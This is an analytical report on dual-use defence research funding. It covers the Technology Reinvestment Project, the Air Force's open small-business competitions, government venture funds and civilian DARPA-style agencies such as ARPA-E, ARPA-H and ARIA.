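The first competition drew 2,850 proposals totaling $8.5 billion in requested funding, about $18 for every dollar available, according to the White House report *Putting Technology to Work for America's Future*. Nearly 2,000 of the proposals were for developing new technology. In October 1993 Clinton announced the first 41 winners, who were to receive about $140 million, as reported in MRS Bulletin's *Clinton Announces First Wave of Awards for Technology Reinvestment Project*. After further awards, roughly 70 development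 proposals had won money, or about one in 30.

Congress had tried to direct $123 million of the first year's money to particular technologies or projects. The council refused because the 1992 law required competition, and told the intended recipients to apply like everyone else. California's trade agency complained that projects it had endorsed got nothing. Lee Buchanan, who ran the project at ARPA, replied in the Los Angeles Times' *State Groups Win Major U.S. Grants* that "the allocation is by merit."

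One of the winners was Hi-Shear Technology, a company that made pyrotechnic devices (small explosive charges) for spacecraft and weapons. Its $1.6 million project was meant to turn this technology into light, cheap tools for freeing people from crashed cars, with the fire department of Torrance, California, as a partner. By 1995 Hi-Shear was making and selling two metal-cutting tools, and it saw a possible market in the country's 32,000 fire departments. But the Pentagon wanted to keep pyrotechnics specialists employed, and the company had decided that one of its tools would work better without pyrotechnics, which removed much of the military reason for the grant. ARPA cut the project's funding by $254,000.

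A $2.4 million project in Virginia had the opposite difficulty. In May 1995, ship repairers and a university were still testing recyclable steel pellets as a cleaner, cheaper way to strip paint from hulls. The Navy was an obvious customer, but its specifications did not allow steel pellets, and ARPA had no power to change them.

### What the reviewers found

Both cases come from *Technology Reinvestment Project* (Cooper, 1995), Senate subcommittee testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), as Congress's audit agency was then called. The GAO reviewed 11 randomly selected projects and judged that six aimed directly at a military need and five would help indirectly, for example by preserving a supplier or expanding a commercial market.

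This test was fairly easy to pass, because almost any grant to a defence contractor helps to preserve a supplier, and the GAO was judging what the projects were for, since few had finished. The GAO's more serious finding was that nobody could trace a given project to a particular national-security objective. The law listed several such objectives, along with economic ones such as growth in high-technology industries and help for small businesses, but ARPA had judged proposals against the security objectives as a group.

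The Potomac Institute's panel of retired senior officers and industry executives was much more favourable. It concluded that dual-use development could make weapons better and cheaper, but found that the people who would use a product had seldom identified the military need for it. DARPA paid for the study, and the panel admitted that most of the products were too immature to judge.

The panel and Stowsky disagree about whether public money changed what companies did. Most teams told the panel that they would not have undertaken their projects, at least on the same scale, without the government. Stowsky writes that many recipients volunteered that the grant had only sped up an investment they were already planning. Companies answering a study paid for by their funder had some reason to emphasize the money's importance, so what they told Stowsky is perhaps better evidence. Bringing out a product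 earlier still has some value, but much less than creating one that would not have existed without the grant.

ARPA faced a dilemma. It could most easily show that a company needed the subsidy by funding features that no commercial customer wanted, such as a display that worked in Arctic cold. But such products would not sell in large numbers, so their price would stay high. If ARPA funded what commercial customers did want, critics could say that industry would have paid for it anyway.

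The Potomac Institute later reviewed 112 of the 133 development projects, again with DARPA funding. According to a summary by SSTI, an American organisation that promotes technology-based economic growth, 33 per cent of the technologies had entered military service, compared with an estimated 18 per cent for traditional defence research. A third, possibly including some of the same projects, had become commercial products, and the reviewers expected another 61 per cent to follow soon.

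The military result is the best evidence in the project's favour. Even if all 21 projects left out of the review had failed, the rate would have been about 28 per cent. However, the winners had already shown that they could reach a market within five years, and they had beaten about 30 rivals for each award in the first round. Traditional defence research probably includes more early, speculative work, which would lower its rate however it was funded. A count of transitions also gives a minor component the same weight as a major weapon. The 61 per cent is a forecast, and a total commercial success rate of 94 per cent would be extraordinary for any research programme.

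### Why it ended

Critics saw the project as industrial policy (government support for chosen industries) at the military's expense. They doubted that officials could pick commercial winners, and they saw little reason for the Pentagon to pay while it was cutting its forces. Money had gone to projects that the armed services had not asked for. Air Force officials told the Potomac panel that they supported the idea but worried about paying for work that industry would do anyway. Others said that dual-use research had no merit if it took money from the services' core programmes.

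Congress tightened the rules twice. In September 1994 it withheld the 1995 money until the services were full members of the council and helped choose technologies and projects. After Republicans won control of Congress that November, another law required military representatives to hold a majority on the selection panels and required a report on the military need for every new project. ARPA dropped the education and small-manufacturer programmes. The 1995 competition attracted just over 140 proposals and produced 34 winners, according to Aviation Week's *DOD picks 34 projects for TRP support; cost is $289.1 million*. The Pentagon closed the project at the end of fiscal 1996.

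By then the project had few supporters. Unions and peace groups had lost interest when it did not replace defence jobs. Large contractors disliked sharing awards with new competitors, and many companies preferred the tax breaks that Republicans were offering. Because it had refused to reserve money for favoured projects, members of Congress also had little to defend at home. Stowsky contrasts this with a Commerce Department programme to advise manufacturers, which had more than 40 centres in over 30 states and which the same Republican Congress expanded.

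Defenders replied, correctly, that Congress had acted before there were any results to judge. A company that won an award in late 1993 had until 1998 to show that its technology could support itself, and a commission set up by Congress had warned in 1992 that research of this kind could take a decade or longer to produce anything for the market. The GAO was told that one project, a lighter helicopter gear, would probably not enter use until about 2010. More than 130 development projects continued after the Technology Reinvestment Project closed, so the later review had results to count. But early results would not have answered the main complaint, which was about who should pay for commercial technology.

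### The successors

The Pentagon replaced the project with two smaller programmes, described in Laser Focus World's *Dual-use technology is still big business*. One had $100 million to find commercial products that could go into existing tanks, aircraft and other equipment to make them cheaper to run or maintain. An auditor could check whether it met this single aim, since the armed forces know roughly what they spend on maintenance.

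The other began with $85 million and became the Dual Use Science and Technology Program. Industry still had to share the cost, but the armed services now had to put in money too and helped choose the projects. By about 2000 the program had started 283 projects, with roughly $400 million from the Pentagon and $440 million from industry, according to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service. DVIDS's *DoD presents dual use technology awards* reports that the aim was for the services to treat such projects as normal business by the time the pilot funding ended in fiscal 2002.

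Making the services pay was a good answer to the complaint that nobody in the military wanted the results, since a service that gives up part of its own budget for a project presumably expects something useful from it. But the change left out part of the civilian case. The service is paying for security and the company for profit, so neither has much reason to count spillovers to other firms or to the public. A project with large spillovers, modest profits and a small military use would have been harder to fund under the new rules than under the old ones.

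### Judging a programme with two aims

A programme with two aims can look bad when judged on either aim alone and still be the best use of the money. Suppose that a dollar of ordinary weapons research yields $1.10 in security benefits and $0.10 in civilian benefits, and that a dollar of civilian research yields the reverse. A dual-use project that yields $0.70 of each is worth $1.40, compared with $1.20 for either alternative. But a general who counts only security benefits will see $0.70 instead of $1.10, and a civilian official who counts only civilian benefits will see the same shortfall.

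It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overrate the dual-use project. If it yields only $0.50 of military benefit and $0.50 of civilian benefit, it is worth $1.00 and is the worst of the three. Its managers can still defend it by telling the general about the civilian benefits and the civilian official about the military ones.

ARPA could have made both mistakes less likely by writing down what each project was supposed to achieve for military users and for civilian users, and checking the two sets of results separately. Hi-Shear's cutting tools would then have counted as a civilian gain and a military disappointment. Auditors would still have needed to know how much military benefit was worth giving up for civilian benefit, and vice versa, but the 1992 law listed its objectives without ranking them.

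## The US Air Force's open small-business competitions

None of the reviews of the Technology Reinvestment Project compared its winners with similar companies that had lost, so they could not show what the awards had changed. A later Pentagon scheme allows that comparison. Since 2018 the US Air Force has run two kinds of competition for small firms at the same time, one for particular military products and the other for technology that firms already plan to sell to civilians. Economists obtained the scores of both winners and losers.

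### How the small-business programme works

Both competitions belong to the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), which Congress created in 1982. Any federal agency that spends at least $100 million a year on research outside its own laboratories must reserve 3.2 per cent of that money for small firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Agencies that spend $1 billion or more reserve another 0.45 per cent, under a second programme, for small firms working with a university or other research institution. The totals below include both programmes. Firms must be mainly American-owned, run for profit and have no more than 500 employees.

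Agencies have put more than $81 billion into over 34,000 firms since 1982, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). The Pentagon, the largest funder, made $2.3 billion of the $4.5 billion in new awards in fiscal 2023, according to GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025).

Because the law fixes the share, the programme does not have to compete with weapons for money each year, as the Technology Reinvestment Project did. But an agency must set the money aside whether or not it has much use for small firms' ideas. Some of the programme managers who described their schemes for the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) seemed mainly concerned with meeting the legal requirement.

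The programme has three phases. A Phase I award pays a firm to find out whether an idea is feasible, and a Phase II award pays for further development, usually a prototype. In Phase III the programme no longer pays, and the firm has to sell the result to private customers or to a military office with its own budget.

Past winners have a legal advantage at that point, because the military can buy from them without another competition. AFWERX's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Webinar Q&A* (2026), from the Air Force office that manages the programme, explains that either a Phase I or Phase II award is enough. Covington's *Digital Force Technologies, Inc* (2025) reports that in May 2025 GAO, which also rules on contract disputes, decided that a single component derived from earlier SBIR work could justify buying a larger system this way.

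### Conventional and open topics

In a conventional competition, the Air Force describes what it wants, often in great detail. Topics have included a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft and safe, large lithium-ion batteries for intercontinental missiles. Most conventional topics come from the Air Force's research laboratory.

The open topics, which began in May 2018, do not specify a technology. A firm proposes something it is already developing for commercial customers and uses the first award to look for a part of the Air Force that might buy it. The firm only has to produce a report at this stage. This first award was about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months under a conventional topic. Phase II awards ranged from $300,000 to $2 million.

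The Air Force introduced open topics because it thought its usual suppliers were falling behind. In 1976 the patents of the largest defence contractors had about 15 per cent more influence on later inventions than those of comparable firms. By 2019 they had 15 to 40 per cent less, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*. Officials also worried that the small-business programme kept paying the same firms. They hoped open topics would attract companies that had never considered the military as a customer.

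### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) uses regression discontinuity, which compares applicants that narrowly won with applicants that narrowly lost. Comparing all winners with all losers would overstate the awards' effect, because firms that win research awards are usually better than firms that lose.

Three evaluators separately scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects. The Air Force ranked the proposals within each topic and funded them from the top until the money ran out. Firms just above and just below the funding cut-off were probably much alike, so a large difference in their later outcomes is likely to come from the award. The researchers checked 11 characteristics of the firms from before the decision, including earlier patents and military contracts, and found no jump at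 the cut-off.

In simplified form, they estimated

Y = b₁·A + b₂·(A × O) + rank + topic + error

Y is an outcome, such as whether the firm later won a military contract. A is 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser, and O is 1 for an open topic and 0 for a conventional one. The effect of a conventional award is b₁, and the effect of an open award is b₁ + b₂. The rank term adjusts for firms with better proposals doing better even without an award, and the topic term limits comparisons to firms in the same competition. The estimate uses all applicants but gives more weight to those near the cut-off.

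The main sample has 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,227 applied to 328 conventional topics and 1,056 applied to six open ones. The study followed them until January 2023, at least 37 months after the last award. The next table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Outcome after the award decision | Average for all applicants | Effect of a conventional award | Effect of an open award | Difference |
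|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR, over $50,000 | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 | 20.0 |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 | 12.4 |
| Any patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 | 17.6 |
| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 | 8.4 |
| More than one SBIR award | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 | −10.0 |

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in return for shares. The differences in the first four rows are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. None of the effects of conventional awards is significant at that level, although the fall in patents and the rise in further SBIR awards come close.

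The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Howell and colleagues report a p-value of 0.019 for the open award's effect on military contracts, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 21 points. When they used all 21,365 proposals in their data, going back to 2003, the effect on contracts fell to 7.4 points, while the effects on venture capital and patents hardly changed. Part of the gap between open and conventional topics comes from conventional winners doing worse than the firms they narrowly beat. This difference accounts for about half of the gap in patents and may be partly due to chance.

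Six open competitions are also few for a study that treats each competition as a separate trial, so the researchers ran another test, designed for small samples, on firms within two places of the cut-off. This test gave the strongest evidence for the commercial outcome, venture capital. A difference as large as the one they found would arise by chance less than 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for patents and about 7 per cent for military contracts.

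If the estimates are right, the Phase I awards were cheap. Each was $50,000, so the Air Force spent about $440,000 for every additional firm that won a military contract, and the same awards brought venture capital to about as many additional firms. That figure excludes administrative costs and the much larger Phase II awards, which averaged about $830,000. Howell and colleagues found no effect from winning a Phase II award, but the prospect of one may have helped attract investors to Phase I winners.

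### Whether open topics simply attracted better firms

About 10 per cent of applicants to open topics already had venture capital, compared with 2 per cent for conventional topics, and a larger share were based near San Francisco, Boston or New York. If the benefit of open topics came only from attracting these firms, the Air Force could have achieved it by recruiting them and continuing to write detailed topics.

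The researchers tested this in three ways. First, they allowed for each firm's age, size and type of technology, which made little difference to the results. Second, they used software to measure how varied the proposals were for each topic in the conventional programme, assuming that less specific topics attract more varied ideas. Winning a specific topic reduced a firm's chance of a later patent by 3.4 percentage points, while winning a less specific one raised it by about 4. Third, they studied 507 firms that had applied to a conventional topic before applying to an open one. Among these firms, an open award raised the chance of a military contract by 15 to 16 points and of a patent by 11.

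The venture capital result is less robust. Among the 507 firms, the effect was about 6 points and no longer significant after the usual adjustments. In the main sample, the advantage of open over conventional awards was 22 points for the younger half of firms and almost nothing for the older half. Investors rarely put venture capital into an established research contractor, whatever award it has won. Openness itself therefore seems to help with contracts and patents, but an agency that wants private investment probably also needs applicants whom investors would consider.

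Howell and colleagues think open awards work because firms know about uses for their technology that the Air Force has not thought of. A firm that has found an interested military customer can show this to investors, who then see a chance of much larger contracts. The right to sell without competition does not seem to explain the extra contracts, because conventional winners have the same right and gained nothing measurable from it.

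### Repeat winners

Critics call firms that live on a series of small awards "SBIR mills". Such a firm becomes good at writing proposals and has little reason to develop a product. Howell and colleagues argue that firms can do this at the Pentagon because its programme is so large and offers so many similar contracts. In the 2010s only 20 to 25 per cent of the programme's Phase I money went to firms that had won none of its awards in the previous three years, down from about 35 per cent in the mid-1990s. At the Energy Department, which makes awards under the same law, the share was about half in 2019.

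Firms that have won before may win again simply because they are good at research. Comparing firms just above and just below the award cut-off, which are of similar quality, shows whether one win makes the next more likely. In the main sample, a conventional award raised the chance of holding more than one SBIR award by 9.3 percentage points, from a very low base. The evidence from 2003 to 2016 is statistically firmer, with an increase of 5.7 percentage points on an average of 24 per cent. Open awards did not raise the chance of holding more than one SBIR award.

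Repeat winners do not necessarily waste the money, since a firm that solves one narrow problem after another for the Air Force may be giving good value. Howell and colleagues reply that a prototype is of no use to the military unless its adoption is funded from another budget. This is mostly right, but a cheap study that stops the Air Force from pursuing a bad idea is also useful, even though it would count as a failure on every measure in the table.

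Open topics may also produce their own repeat winners. Nearly all the firms that applied in 2020 were new to the programme, but the open competitions were only two years old. Congress has tried to limit repeat winning directly. A 2022 law set stricter performance tests for firms with more than 50 awards, according to the National Academies, and from fiscal 2027 agencies must limit how many proposals each firm can submit.

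### What the outcomes leave out

A later military contract is a weak measure of military usefulness because it does not show that soldiers or pilots ended up better equipped. The researchers also could link contracts only to firms, not to particular technologies, so a contract might be unrelated to the award. For example, Aevum, which designs rockets launched from drones, won an open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract two months later, before its three months of research were due to end. The award may have helped the company make contacts, but the results of the research can hardly have been the reason for the contract.

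The civilian measures have a similar weakness. The study's main example of success is Anduril, a military hardware and software company founded in 2017. Its first government contract was an open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. In 2024 the Air Force chose it as one of two companies to build a new type of drone aircraft, ahead of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. This increased competition for Pentagon contracts, but the study would count private investment in a weapons company as commercial innovation, just as it would count investment in a medical-device company. Even for civilian products, private investment reflects the profits investors expect, not spillovers.

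The method also compares winners with losers, so it does not show whether the total across all firms rose. If an award persuades investors with limited money to back the winner instead of the firm ranked just below it, the study records a gain even though total investment has not changed. The same applies to military contracts. Some of the extra patents probably represent new work, since one firm's patent does not usually take one away from a rival.

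Three years was long enough to see contracts and funding rounds but too short to see most products become established. The results also come only from the Air Force, although about half of the later contracts were with other parts of the Pentagon. Howell and colleagues expect open topics to suit software and interchangeable components better than submarines or fighter jets. They found a larger advantage in military contracts among firms outside aerospace and defence, but they knew the industry of only about half the firms. Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell was an unpaid Pentagon adviser during the research, so the study was not fully independent of the organisation it evaluated.

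Even so, the study is evidence against the view, held by critics of the Technology Reinvestment Project, that seeking civilian uses reduces the military benefit. The awards aimed at commercial technology did better on the military measure as well as the civilian ones. But the study compared two ways of spending defence money, so it does not show whether the same $50,000 would have done more good in a civilian programme.

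### How many awards lead to regular military purchases

Nobody has a reliable count of how many open awards have led to regular military purchases. GAO concluded in September 2025 that data on Phase III were too poor to show whether open or conventional topics did better. The federal contracts database has a field for marking a purchase as Phase III, but officials do not have to fill it in. Firms also have few obligations to report sales after an award ends.

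GAO could follow awards only as far as Phase II. Among the Pentagon's Phase I awards from fiscal 2019 to 2021, conventional awards were more likely than open ones to reach Phase II by 2023. Howell and colleagues asked whether an award changed a firm's prospects, while GAO compared how often each kind of award advanced, so the two findings do not conflict. A conventional topic usually starts with an office that wants the product, while winners of open competitions still have to find such an office. Still, the good results for contracts do not imply a high rate of adoption.

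The National Academies heard the same concern from smaller Pentagon agencies, which received many open proposals that matched none of their needs and had trouble finding reviewers for them. SBTC (2022), a trade group for small technology firms, recommended checking in advance that a purchasing office is interested in each topic. That would probably help some firms make sales, but taken far enough, it would turn open topics back into conventional ones and exclude ideas that no office had thought to ask for.

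Auditors have better evidence on whether the scheme reached new firms. In an earlier review of 1,001 open winners and 771 conventional winners, GAO found that 43 per cent of open winners had never held a federal contract, compared with 14 per cent of conventional winners. The Air Force also issued the first open awards more than 100 days faster, on average, than conventional ones.

Cohen (2026) cites a more flattering figure from the National Academies' review, which found that firms in the programme attract more than $4 of other Pentagon money for each SBIR dollar. This figure does not measure the programme's effect, because the military gives both kinds of money to firms it already thinks well of, and some of those firms would have won the other contracts anyway.

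In 2022, without waiting for better data, Congress required every part of the Pentagon with an SBIR programme to hold at least one open competition a year, modelled on the Air Force scheme. Many of these competitions differ from the Air Force's, and GAO judged more than half of the Pentagon's open topics in fiscal 2023 to be somewhat narrow. About half the proposals won in the competitions that Howell and colleagues studied, compared with only 16 per cent of open proposals across the Pentagon in 2023. Their estimate is based on firms near the old cut-off, so it may not apply to firms near the new one.

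### The lapse of 2025 and the new law

Although its reserved share of the budget had protected the programme from competition for money, its legal authority expired on 30 September 2025 while Congress was debating changes to it, and agencies stopped making new awards. The Senate passed a renewal on 3 March 2026 and the House on 17 March, according to Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The president signed it on 13 April, extending the programme until 30 September 2031. The Air Force had opened new competitions by the end of April (Clouse, *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*, 2026).

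The new law expands the screening of firms for foreign influence and allows "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million for firms that have already won a Phase II award. Each award must be matched by new money from private investors, other government budgets or both. For Pentagon awards, a senior purchasing official must also commit to including the technology in the department's spending plans. The Air Force had a similar scheme, and *The $3.5 billion question*, a 2025 opinion article in Breaking Defense, had urged Congress to extend the idea to the other services.

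That commitment directly addresses the lack of a buyer. But the evidence for larger awards is weaker than for small ones, because the benefits in the Air Force study came from first awards of $50,000. The matching rule is also a poor test of private demand if another government office can supply the matching funds.

### Government venture funds

Some governments buy shares in young companies instead of paying them for research. The best-known security fund that does this is In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that the CIA helped set up in 1999 to find technology for intelligence agencies. Britain has a similar fund. In-Q-Tel invested early in Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth. Like GPS, Keyhole is an example people chose after it had succeeded.

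These funds usually invest alongside private investors, which makes it hard to know what the public money adds. If a company would have raised the same amount anyway, the government has mainly changed who owns the shares. The government may still benefit from, say, early access to the product or a version adapted for its own use, but it should count that as a security benefit and not also take credit for the civilian product.

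The Air Force study provides the closest evidence. When the Air Force offered to match outside money in Phase II, winners became more likely to raise venture capital, but open awards had this effect even without the offer. So some of these firms probably would not have found investors as soon, or at all, without the award. However, a research award differs from a purchase of shares, and a fund that chooses companies because investors already like them would be less likely to make a difference.

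A high rate of private investment in a fund's companies therefore proves little. A fund could learn more by scoring every company it considers, keeping the scores of those it narrowly rejects, and checking a few years later how many of the rejected companies found the money elsewhere.

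## Civilian agencies modelled on DARPA

Several governments have set up civilian agencies modelled on DARPA, even though a firm with a civilian research grant, unlike one with an Air Force award, usually has to look for a buyer outside the organisation that funded it. The record of these agencies helps to show how much of DARPA's success comes from its methods and how much from being part of the Pentagon.

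### The four agencies

The United States has two civilian agencies modelled on DARPA, ARPA-E for energy and ARPA-H for health. Britain has the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Germany has the Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND). The figures for the first three come mainly from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026) and ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026).

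| | ARPA-E | ARPA-H | ARIA | SPRIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | Law of 2007, first money in 2009 | 2022 | Law of 2022, began work in 2023 | 2019 |
| Budget | $350 million in fiscal 2026 | $1.5 billion in fiscal 2026 | £152 million spent in 2025–26 | About €1 billion planned for its first ten years |
| Legal freedoms | Project money does not expire at the end of the year | Contracts outside the usual purchasing rules, faster hiring | Exempt from freedom-of-information law | Can invest in companies with fewer ministry approvals |
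| Likely buyers | Utilities, manufacturers, fuel companies | Hospitals, insurers, drug companies | Varies by programme | Varies by programme |
| Position in 2026 | President requests $200 million for 2027 | President requests $945 million for 2027 | Budget due to grow until 2030 | Operating under a 2023 law that loosened its rules |

Germany divided DARPA's role between two bodies. SPRIND looks for civilian breakthroughs, while the Cyber Agency handles security research with funding from the defence and interior ministries. SPRIND can also buy shares in companies, which makes it partly a government venture fund. As with other such funds, it is hard to know what would have happened without its money.

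### ARPA-E's record

Outsiders have studied ARPA-E's results, although the main studies are now several years old. Congress asked the National Academies to review the agency after its first six years. *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found no sign that it was failing and no need for major reform. About half of its projects had published results in academic journals, about a quarter had attracted further funding and about 13 per cent had produced patents. No project had yet transformed the energy market, and the reviewers thought it was too early to expect that. The review did not measure what similar teams had achieved without ARPA-E's money.

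Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, followed 25 start-ups from ARPA-E's first group of 60 award winners of all kinds. They compared these start-ups, which won their funding in 2010, with 1,262 other young American clean-technology firms. Some of the other firms had applied to ARPA-E and been rejected, and others had won grants from the Energy Department's regular office for renewable energy and efficiency.

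The next table, calculated from their estimates, compares each group with clean-technology firms that had neither kind of grant and were not known to have applied to ARPA-E. A value of 2 means twice as much, or twice the odds. The estimates adjust for each firm's age, technology, and earlier patents and venture capital. A dagger marks differences significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | ARPA-E winners | Rejected by ARPA-E | Ordinary Energy Department grant |
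|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed, 2011–14 | 2.2 † | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Venture capital raised, 2011–17 | 1.9 | 0.1 † | 1.8 † |
| Odds of being bought or listed on a stock market | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Odds of surviving to the end of 2019 | 1.4 | 0.3 † | 0.8 |

Firms that won ARPA-E awards filed patents at about twice the rate of similar firms, but they did not clearly do better as businesses. After 2010, 52 per cent of the winners raised venture capital, compared with 40 per cent of other clean-technology firms. Much of that gap reflects an earlier advantage, because 56 per cent of the winners already had venture capital before the award.

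With only 25 winners, however, the study could easily have missed a real benefit, even if ARPA-E's money did help firms attract investors. The 95 per cent range for venture capital runs from 0.7 to 5.1 times the amount that similar firms raised.

The winners did much better than the rejected applicants, who raised about a tenth as much venture capital as similar firms. ARPA-E may attract risky, expensive projects that investors avoid, and its awards may then have brought the winners back to an ordinary level. Alternatively, its programme directors may have picked the better firms. Goldstein and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. Their rejected firms were relatively strong, since ARPA-E had publicly "encouraged" them, but the agency did not rank them. The directors chose mainly by their own judgement, a freedom that defines the ARPA model but makes it harder to evaluate,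 because there was no cut-off score at which to compare narrow winners with narrow losers.

The year 2010 was also unusual because venture capitalists had just abandoned much of clean technology after poor returns, while a stimulus law had sharply increased public energy research. More than a third of the 25 firms worked on energy storage. Later groups of firms may have fared differently.

### Small awards at the Energy Department

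The Energy Department's small-business awards, a simpler civilian programme, provide firmer evidence. Sabrina Howell, who later co-wrote the Air Force study, used the same method to study them in *Financing Innovation* (2017). She found that a first award of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 per cent to 19 per cent. It also led to more patents and made the firm more likely to earn revenue. The much larger second awards did little to attract investors.

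Howell attributes the effect to the prototype that the first award pays for, which shows investors that the technology works. Firms that had the most trouble raising money benefited most. The Energy Department was not going to buy the products, so the result is good evidence that a government can help a technology attract private money without being its customer.

In the data Goldstein and colleagues collected, firms with these small-business awards patented at about half the rate of other clean-technology firms. Many of the award winners were a different kind of company, and 40 per cent were not in clean technology. This does not contradict Howell, who compared winners with firms that had applied for the same awards and narrowly lost.

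### Whether the model needs a military customer

George Freeman, a former British science minister who supported ARIA's creation, points out that the agency "doesn't have the US defence procurement budget behind it" (Grove, 2026, *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*). The argument is that once research produces a prototype, somebody has to pay for the first expensive units. An army may pay a high price for a device that keeps soldiers alive. Its orders pay for a factory, the maker learns to produce the device more cheaply, and civilian customers can afford it later.

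Energy technology rarely gets such a start. Electricity from a new kind of power plant is the same as electricity from an old one, so customers have little reason to pay more for it. The new plant must compete on price before mass production has made it cheap. Investors also wait longer for returns than they do with software. ARPA-E's results fit this account, since its start-ups had more inventions than similar firms but no clear business advantage.

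DARPA's history only partly supports the argument. Siri and the Dragon dictation software found civilian customers, while the armed services turned down or delayed other technologies that DARPA developed for them. A military buyer seems less important for software than for batteries or reactors, because software is cheap to copy once it works.

The other reply is that there are large civilian buyers too. Americans spend nearly $5 trillion a year on health care, several times the defence budget, and the department that contains ARPA-H also runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. In Britain, the National Health Service could be the main customer for any treatments that come from ARIA's £69 million programme on brain disorders.

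These buyers can afford new technology but often have little urgency to adopt it, partly because they have no enemy that might get it first. An insurer that pays to prevent an illness may lose the saving to a competitor when the patient switches insurers. A utility that installs untested equipment risks power cuts and a dispute with its regulator over the cost.

Governments can create urgency by guaranteeing a market for a technology before it is ready or competitive. From 2000 Germany made grid companies buy solar power at a guaranteed price and pass the cost on to consumers, which gave panel makers a market long before they could compete without support. NASA ordered cargo flights to the International Space Station while private companies were still developing the rockets. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain and the United States ordered vaccines before trials had finished. Kate Bingham,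 who led the British effort, now sits on ARIA's board.

These cases show that a civilian buyer can do what the Pentagon does, but only if somebody with a purchasing budget decides to. ARPA-E cannot order a utility to buy a battery. Since 2019, its SCALEUP scheme has paid for larger demonstrations of technologies the agency has already funded. A demonstration may persuade a customer that a product works, but it does not commit anyone to buy it. Goldstein and colleagues suggest filling this gap with public purchasing programmes and more money for demonstrations.

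ARPA-H relied partly on a hub in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to bring in investors. In February 2026, members of Congress wrote that projects on cancer surgery and rural hospital care would be at risk if the government closed the hub, according to GBH's *Feds plan to close ARPA-H hub in Cambridge* (2026). ARIA has nine "activation partners", including investors and start-up programmes, to help turn its research into companies and products. It pays all of them except the AI company DeepMind.

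Private investors can move a company abroad, which a national army is unlikely to do with its suppliers. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reports that Paul Drayson, another former science minister, worried at a September hearing that ARIA's mostly American partners would become "acquisition partners". Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive and a former DARPA official, replied that the partners must spend ARIA's money in Britain and that a company's survival matters more. Both points matter to the British taxpayer, because a company that survives in California still produces knowledge but pays most of its wages there.

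Comparisons of defence and civilian research should also include the cost of a guaranteed market. German consumers paid a great deal for early solar power. Similarly, when the Pentagon turns a DARPA prototype into a product, much of the money comes from budgets outside DARPA. Crediting the whole benefit to DARPA's research makes that research look cheaper than it was, and a civilian agency without a purchasing budget look worse by comparison.

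### An AI programme for rare diseases

ARPA-H's MATRIX project shows how a civilian aim affects the choice of research. It uses machine learning to look for existing drugs that might treat diseases with no approved therapy. The more than 10,000 known rare diseases together affect about one American in ten, but only a few hundred have a safe and effective treatment. In 18 months the project produced 66.7 million scores predicting how well each of more than 3,000 drugs might work against each of 22,000 diseases.

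A military medical programme would probably start with wounds and infections that threaten troops. Drug companies also have little reason to test new uses for drugs whose patents have expired, because sales may never repay the cost of a clinical trial. A civilian agency can justify this work by its benefit to patients, even when it has almost no military value and offers little profit.

MATRIX also avoids much of the customer problem, because the drugs already exist and American doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for another disease. It still needs evidence that its predictions are right. ARPA-H describes a patient with POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder, who left intensive care after MATRIX's tools helped to identify a combination of drugs. That one recovery is encouraging, but researchers would have to test a sample of the highest-scoring drug-disease pairs in trials to learn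 how often the scores are right.

The civilian aim makes publication easier, because opponents gain nothing from learning that an old drug treats a rare disease, and the scores are more useful if doctors everywhere can check them. But companies still have commercial reasons to keep data private. ARPA-H's target for fiscal 2027 is for 75 per cent of its new programmes and projects to have a plan for sharing data and making results reproducible. DARPA, although a defence agency, gave away the tools from its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition it ran with ARPA-H. In AI, the civilian aim probably affects which problems an agency chooses more than how openly it publishes.

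### Early evidence on ARPA-H and ARIA

Most of the evidence on the two newer agencies comes from the agencies themselves. ARPA-H reports technical progress, such as printing a full-sized heart structure in four hours, towards its goal of printing a working heart in under one hour. These results do not show whether ARPA-H's methods did better than ordinary health research grants would have.

ARPA-H has missed some of its own management targets. In fiscal 2025 it had 27 programme managers against a target of 50, and it committed 6.9 per cent of its money within the first year against a target of 60 per cent. It can commit the rest later, but speed is supposed to be one of the main advantages of the ARPA model. With about half its planned managers, the agency may also struggle to supervise projects closely.

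ARIA's spending rose from £30.7 million in 2024–25 to £152.3 million in 2025–26, when it also began evaluating its programmes annually. It now has 15 programmes. According to Grove, its interim measures cover new research communities, new technical capabilities and flows of private money. By early 2026, ARIA counted 15 new companies and nine others that had set up a British headquarters after working with it.

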